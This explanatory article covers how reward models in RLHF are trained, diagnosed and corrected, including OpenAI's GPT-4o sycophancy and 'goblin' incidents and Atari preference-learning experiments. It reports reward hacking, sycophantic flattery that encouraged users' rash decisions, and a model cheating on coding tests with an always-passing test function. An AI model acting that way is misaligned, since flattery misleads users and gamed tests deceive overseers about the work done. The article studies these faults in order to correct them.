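# Methods for diagnosing and correcting reward models in preference-based training

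## How reward models learn from preferences and where they go wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another AI system's output, giving high scores to output people would probably like and low scores to output they would probably dislike. Developers fit it to human judgements, then train the other system, called the policy, to earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the version now in use. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using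 RLHF on their chatbots.

Before rewards were learned from preferences, a designer usually had to write the reward by hand, and policies exploited its gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than defining a good answer. A learned reward has gaps too, but nobody can find them by reading a formula, because the reward is encoded in the parameters of a neural network.

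### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages in training a chat assistant. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on human-written answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which one or more models produce two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. In PRISM, a public dataset of judgements from 1,500 people in 75 countries, one person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that this might have changed and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, so this comparison alone can't show whether the person preferred the answer because it was correct or because it was longer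 and more cautious.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the person preferred, $y_l$ for the other one and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The model assumes that the chance of the preference depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

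The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. Developers usually take a language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimise the logistic loss over $n$ comparisons:

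$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training therefore raises the score of any feature that preferred responses have and rejected ones lack, whether or not people cared about that feature.

In the third stage the policy, starting from the fine-tuned model, trains on this objective:

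$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to each possible response, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a reference policy that is typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much more likely, on average and on a logarithmic scale, the policy makes its responses than the reference policy would, and it is zero when the two agree. The number $\tau$ sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized.

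This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\tau = 1$, a response that scores 2 points above another gains on it by a factor of about 7. With $\tau = 0.5$ the factor is about 55. In practice developers only approach this solution, most famously with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards responses that scored well. The penalty earns its place: without it, Casper and colleagues note, language models in this kind of training often drift into nonsensical text.

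People do not judge responses in the third stage. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open training recipe, takes its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but does not use the human choices recorded there. Each reward is the score from a publicly available reward model minus a penalty that grows with the length of the response.

### Reward hacking and its three sources

The policy trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from, but the policy moves away from those responses towards the ones with the highest scores, including some that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve what people want. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)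 shows the typical course. Researchers trained policies against an LLM judge (a language model that assesses responses in place of a person) that had a bias, such as favouring self-praise, and tracked a clean score alongside. From a certain training step on, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off, a stage called overoptimisation. Policies that went through it also did worse on benchmarks in the same subject area.

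A reward model can come to overrate a response in three different ways, and the remedies differ.

The labels may not reflect what people want, and Casper and colleagues collect evidence of this. People who checked machine-written summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors. In a robotics experiment, people judged a simulated hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping it. Raters disagree with each other too. Three projects reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score ends up reflecting the majority's preference. Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer an answer. Suppose raters always value one kind of answer at 1. They value another kind at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0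 otherwise. The second kind is worth 4 on average by the raters' own valuation, but it loses 60% of its comparisons. A reward model that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore prefer the kind that raters value less on average.

A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels when a feature only correlates with good answers in the data. For example, Casper and colleagues explain that if the base model tends to sound confident when it is right, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good. Many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. A reward model is biased when the rule it learns consistently favours a feature that people, on reflection, do not value.

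Reward models can also go wrong on inputs that the comparisons never covered. A reward model gives a score to any text, but the score may mean very little for text far from its training data. Casper and colleagues point out that the policy will learn to produce such text. The common remedy is to periodically collect new comparisons on the policy's own responses. Collecting them too often wastes labels, while collecting them too rarely gives the policy time to drift away from the data the reward model was trained on.

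A developer can't tell from an oddly high score alone what caused it, and the right fix depends on the cause. Collecting more comparisons won't correct a mistake that raters make consistently, and carefully relabelling existing data won't help with kinds of responses that have no labels.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that 1 response in 200 has some feature that the reward model overrates so badly that such a response always scores highest. Only about 1 in 100 randomly drawn pairs contains the feature, so the flaw hardly shows in them. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to use a reward model without further training, selects the highest-scoring of N responses to each prompt. With 64 responses, the chance that none has the feature is $(199/200)^{64}$, or about 0.73, so the selected response has the feature about 27% of the time. The figure is 8% with 16 responses and 72% with 256.

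Policy training can amplify the same error. If responses with the feature score 3 points higher than the rest, which all score the same, then under the exact solution above their share rises from 0.5% to 9% with $\tau = 1$ and to 67% with $\tau = 0.5$.

Training would end up there if it ran to completion, but it may stop well short. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that wrong scores on initially improbable responses barely alter the course of training, because each response affects the policy in proportion to its probability. Some errors even help, since a low score for a mediocre response can keep the policy from settling on it. In two settings of the rubric experiments, the policies never exploited the judge's bias. The researchers suspect the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the policies to come across in the time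 they had, which fits the first result. But in the proof, the probability below which a response counts as safe shrinks exponentially as training goes on, so a flaw affecting 1 in 200 responses could be harmless in a short run but still cause problems if training continues, and rarity offers no such protection under best-of-64 sampling.

### What accuracy scores can and cannot predict

The standard check on a reward model is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model gives the preferred response the higher score on comparisons that were not used to fit it. Public benchmarks measure this on a shared set of comparisons. The first widely used one, RewardBench (2024), covers chat, safety and reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good reward models from better ones.

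*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, around 70% of them unpublished questions from real conversations with chatbots. Each prompt normally comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Five of its six domains test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, ties, has questions with several equally good answers, and a reward model loses marks if it prefers some of them to others. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork, averaged 84.1, with 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on exact instructions. In June 2026, that average was still near the top of the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), and in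 September *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still used RewardBench 2 as one of five standard tests. Another of the five, RM-Bench, checks whether a reward model notices small differences in content despite distractions of length and formatting. The best RM-Bench score listed in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) is 96.0, which leaves less room for improvement.

How well such scores predict results depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers. When they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, the correlation mostly disappeared. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring models did not improve the policy at all, mainly those built on a different base model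 from the policy's. The paper describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

Other studies have found an even weaker link between reward models' ranking accuracy and how well training turns out. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best reward models' scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and the correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In most of that work, another reward model stood in for true human preference, which is a weakness, though using a GPT model as the judge gave similar trends.

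Accuracy can miss problems such as a bias toward longer answers. In the training runs of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters led the policy to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths much more stable. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a starker case. It compared two judges that write out their reasons before naming the better response, which scored 87.9 and 88.5 on a version of RewardBench 2 with two responses per prompt. Each judge then supplied the reward for the same starting policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the slightly higher-scoring judge collapsed, while the other kept improving.

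Lai and colleagues attribute this to the judges' reasoning. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of the higher-scoring judge's correct verdicts rested on reasoning that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for the other judge. This explanation is plausible, but two judges are not much evidence for it. The judge that did well also belonged to the same model family as the policy, which alone may have helped, given Malik and colleagues' findings on shared base models.

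### The counterfactual pair

An ordinary comparison reveals little about why a reward model preferred one response, because the two responses differ in many ways at once. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze. One response sympathises and then gives three tips in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly picks the first but gives the bulleted list as its reason, and an accuracy test still counts this as a success.

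A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Here both versions would have the same sympathetic reply, with the tips written as bullets in one and as plain sentences in the other. Suppose the reward model scores the bulleted version 1.5 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that 82% of people would prefer that version. If people who read both are evenly split, or prefer the plain sentences because a list seems a cold way to console someone, the reward model is biased towards lists. A single pair could be a fluke, so a proper test repeats the change over many prompts and averages the score differences.

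It is difficult to write two responses that differ only in format. Turning bullets into sentences adds a few connecting words, and if a reward model favors longer responses, those words would also affect its score. The method also depends on somebody suspecting that lists affect the score, so it doesn't test for biases nobody has noticed.

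## ChatGPT's flattery and goblins: tracing a habit back to a reward signal

A bias that nobody tests for can reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and from November 2025 a series of newer models kept mentioning goblins. Both times, staff noticed odd behaviour in a released product and traced it to the rewards behind it. Outsiders can't inspect those rewards, so they largely have to trust OpenAI's diagnoses.

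### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update released on 24 and 25 April made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model encouraged their anger and rash decisions.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned clicks into scores. Nobody has clicked on the new responses a policy writes during training, so presumably a model had to predict the clicks.

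OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. The company has published no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training now pushes towards flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

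A click mostly records how an answer felt when the user read it. OpenAI wrote in its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". If that is right, the flattery is a case of labels that don't match what people want on reflection. The evidence for this is thin, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal.

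The update generally scored well on fixed test sets, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were working on related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as wrong.

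The A/B test was a poor check on this update, which had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so if flattery earned clicks in training, it would earn them in the test too.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to limit the damage from the update. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

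Restoring the old version didn't remove the trait entirely. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the main GPT-5 model with the most recent GPT-4o, months after the rollback. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI doesn't state whether it used the same scorer for training and measurement. If it did, reward hacking could make the improvement look larger than it was. Some outside evidence also suggests an improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, who found that the later GPT-5.2 was substantially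 safer than GPT-4o. It also reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins took longer to explain than its flattery. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Staff didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

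The creatures became much more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

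The habit was growing from one release to the next, though the prompt alone might have produced some of it, since a playful mentor could plausibly mention goblins. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit.

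To test this, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, they compared the scores of responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of responses to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because responses to a request for a fantasy story are likely to mention goblins and might score highly for unrelated reasons. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

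The 76.2% figure measures how consistently the signal favoured creatures, not how strongly, and OpenAI gives neither the size of the score difference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with the signal favouring creatures in 16. A signal indifferent to creatures would favour them in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1 time in 75. If staff examined dozens of signals, one might do so by chance, but this one belonged to the personality where the goblins clustered, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

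The comparison doesn't show whether the signal rewarded goblins themselves or playfulness in general, since the responses with goblins were probably more playful throughout. Scoring pairs of responses that differed only in the word "goblin" would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Goblins become more common in the policy's responses either way, but the distinction matters for the repair because a signal that overrates playfulness in general would go on to promote some other playful habit after the goblins were gone.

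### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in responses written without that prompt. When staff tracked goblin mentions during training, they found that the rate without the prompt had grown by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training under one prompt can change its responses under another.

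OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the model's responses. Some of those responses were then used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given. The model trained on them used the words more readily, including in conversations unrelated to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

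OpenAI did not report how much each route contributed, but a laboratory study prompted by the incident suggests that the reused text could matter a great deal. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on replies that always mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt, then tested them under that prompt and others. When they trained under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that line than under other prompts, so the habit hardly spread. When they trained under "You are a helpful assistant", it spread much more. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others.

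The researchers then trained a model on goblins twice, first without a system prompt and later with a specific one. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned goblins.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

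Training under a specific prompt had almost no effect under other prompts if the model had no earlier goblin training. After the earlier round, the same training raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If this carries over to ChatGPT, reusing responses in general training data could have allowed each further round of Nerdy training to strengthen the habit everywhere, not just in the Nerdy personality. The experiment differs from OpenAI's training in important ways. Its models were much smaller and learned from examples instead of rewards, and every example contained a goblin.

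Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. The closer a training prompt was to that default in the model's internal activations, the further the habit tended to spread. Their remedy penalises the model for moving away from its original responses under the default prompt while it learns a new behaviour under another prompt. With this penalty, the 39.4% rate fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high at 61.0%. The penalty resembles the usual one for leaving the reference policy, except that it applies under a prompt where the new behaviour isn't wanted.

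### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

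OpenAI employees noticed the goblin habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction telling the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026) published the wording on 28 April, a day before OpenAI's explanation of the habit appeared. OpenAI also supplied a command that launches Codex without the instruction.

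Instructing a model not to show a learned habit leaves the habit in place. OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to cheat on coding problems by supplying its own test function, which always passed. It cheated on 49.8% of problems under its training prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly told it not to. OpenAI doesn't report how often its model still mentioned goblins after being instructed not to.

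### What a check before training could have caught

OpenAI uses the term "reward signal" throughout its post and doesn't state that the Nerdy signal was a model trained on human comparisons. It could have been an LLM judge working from a written description of the personality, for example. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that human reviewers unknowingly rewarded the creature metaphors, but OpenAI doesn't say this in its post. The labels needed fixing if reviewers were responsible, or the judge's instructions if it was a judge. The comparison that exposed the signal works in either case because it needs only responses and their scores.

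Staff could have checked the GPT-4o rewards fairly simply, because they already had sycophancy in mind. They could have written counterfactual pairs of replies to users with mistaken beliefs, one agreeing and the other politely correcting the user, and scored each pair with both the old and new mixes of signals. Scoring with the thumbs signal alone wouldn't have been enough, since the problem seems to have come from the combination of signals. Even scoring with the full mix would have missed effects that build up over long conversations or through the model's memory.

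Nobody would have thought to write a pair about goblins. The alternative is to run OpenAI's comparison on every word in the vocabulary and look for those that raise the score. That would produce a long list, and because many of the words would suit a nerdy mentor, a person would still have to spot the one that didn't. Methods that describe a reward model's preferences in words, such as the readable rubrics in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), could shorten the list.

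Rare words are also harder to test. If 1 response in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each task has 100 responses, only about 1 task in 10 has a response with the word to compare with the others. The comparison becomes easier as training makes the word more common, so the best time to run it may be during training rather than before. Tracking the same words under other prompts would also show whether the habit was spreading, which no test of the Nerdy signal alone could do. Some problems will still emerge only after release, and Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes finding them from how users respond.

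If someone had found the preference early, they might well have let it through. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. A reward signal that scores one response at a time can't detect that the same joke has already appeared in thousands of others.

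## Atari agents and chat assistants: collecting new comparisons during training

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery and its references to goblins to particular rewards only after users had encountered both. People can also keep judging a policy while it trains, so that faults in the reward model show up before the policy has fully learned to exploit them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari agents this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

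### Comparing clips while the agent trains

Three processes ran at once. The policy acted in a game or simulator and trained on the reward model's scores. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The third process kept refitting the reward model to the growing set of comparisons. The reward model scored every moment of play, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the difference between the two clips' total scores into a predicted probability that the person would prefer one clip to the other.

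Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each.

The timing of the comparisons mattered a lot. In one variant the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of what the game rewarded. In Pong this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so rallies never ended. The early clips came from a policy that could barely play, so they presumably contained few winning shots for the reward model to learn from.

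Continuing feedback has limits. When the simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, more comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behavior again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

### Choosing which clips to compare

People could judge less than 1% of what the policies did, so the researchers tried to pick the most informative clips. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance that the person prefers the left clip, the variance is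 0.11 and the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 0.9, the variance is zero and the pair isn't sent out.

The rule didn't clearly help. Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation to their goal of asking the question whose answer would be most useful. In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues reported in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that it did no better than random selection and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it.

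A likely weakness is that models fitted to nearly the same comparisons can agree on a wrong answer, and the rule then skips the pairs that would expose the mistake. Disagreement can also be highest on pairs that are hard to judge. Other methods instead look for cases where two models trained for different purposes conflict.

### Plotting learned reward against the game score

Ibarz and colleagues had a better way to find out what a reward model had learned, because Atari games have a score they could check it against. They blanked out the score on the screen so that the system couldn't read it. Their agents began by imitating human demonstrations of nine games, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program compared the clips and preferred the one that earned more points. In the others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement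 learning made the comparisons.

An agent in this setup can play badly for four reasons. The reward model may not fit its labels, the agent may fail to earn the learned reward, the labels may contain accidental errors, or the labeller may want something other than a high score. To tell these apart, the researchers plotted each stretch of play as a dot, with its true score on the horizontal axis and the sum of its learned rewards on the vertical axis.

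If all the dots lie on a rising straight line, the learned reward equals the true score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so policies trained on either would aim for the same play. A rising curve doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reward model gives 1, 2 and 3 to events worth 1, 10 and 100 points. It ranks every pair correctly, but it values two 10-point events (4) above one 100-point event (3). Comparisons make this error likely because comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

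The researchers drew each plot twice, once for stretches of 25 steps, the length of the clips, and once for stretches of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play. If the reward model assigns reward a second late, a short stretch can miss it and the dot falls off the line, while over 1,000 steps such errors mostly cancel. In Q\*bert, a game about recolouring tiles, contractors' labels didn't show whether the agent had covered one tile or two within a clip, but the 1,000-step plot was still well aligned. Timing errors still matter if a policy finds a way to collect badly timed rewards repeatedly.

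With the program's labels, most of the plots were reasonably straight. With contractors' labels, three games departed badly from the line:

- In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about the paddle hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward model it was sometimes worth dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring dangerous rooms, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died. The game's score has no such penalty, and the agent became passive.

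Labelling errors hurt the agent's performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added random errors to the program's labels at similar rates, performance hardly changed in most games, but it fell in Montezuma's Revenge.

In Breakout and Pong, the reward model had learned to match its labels. In their 2017 instructions to Breakout contractors, Christiano and colleagues put hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks. Ibarz and colleagues similarly told theirs to judge only what they could see in the clip. A 1.7-second clip often ends before a good hit has led to anything.

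### Freezing the reward model

Each plot covered only the policy that had trained alongside the reward model. To test the reward models with a different policy, Ibarz and colleagues froze the ones from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed.

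A reward model that looks accurate when plotted on one policy's play can therefore still have loopholes that another policy will exploit. With continuing feedback, a loophole starts to appear in the clips once the policy uses it often, the labeller marks those clips down, and the reward model learns to score that behaviour lower. Game scores dipped temporarily in some of these runs, especially with noisy labels, but the researchers saw lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

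They concluded that continued human feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. That is true when the hacking comes from gaps in what the comparisons cover. The Breakout and Pong agents that learned from contractors also received continued feedback, but it kept training them to value hits over points.

### The overoptimisation curve

Chat assistants have no game score to plot the learned reward against. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed.

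They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed two different curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall.

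The following examples use invented coefficients to illustrate how the gold reward rises and then falls as $d$ grows. For best-of-N with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives $d = 3$ and lowers the gold reward to 0.75. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold reward peaks at 0.74 when $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 7.4$. It drops to 0.45 at twice that distance, and by $d \approx 20$ the policy is no better than before training.

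At any given distance from the reference policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the usual penalty for moving away from that policy. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their settings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, while training four times over the same comparisons gave none.

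It was unclear how much additional data helps until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. The formula implies that the permitted divergence should grow only in proportion to $\log M$, because drifting further risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted very well. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about as well, but returns diminish steeply under either formula. Under the square-root formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

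The theory assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about how good the responses are. Collecting comparisons in rounds breaks that assumption, because each new policy favours the responses that earlier comparisons suggested were good. Gao and colleagues had already worked out what rounds might achieve. Suppose a developer splits a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never change. Then:

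$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example above, covering a distance of 14.8 in one round gives a gold reward of 0.45, while two rounds of 7.4 give 0.74 each, or 1.48 in total. This result depends largely on the assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, so that every round adds as much as the first, without limit. Gao and colleagues noted that this could hold only up to some number of rounds, and they left the experiment to others.

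### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

By then, Anthropic had put training in rounds into practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

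The comparisons came in three batches. The first used responses from the initial models. For the second, the company sampled several responses and kept those that an early reward model scored highly. For the third, it retrained the reward models and policies roughly every week and had the crowdworkers interact with the new policies.

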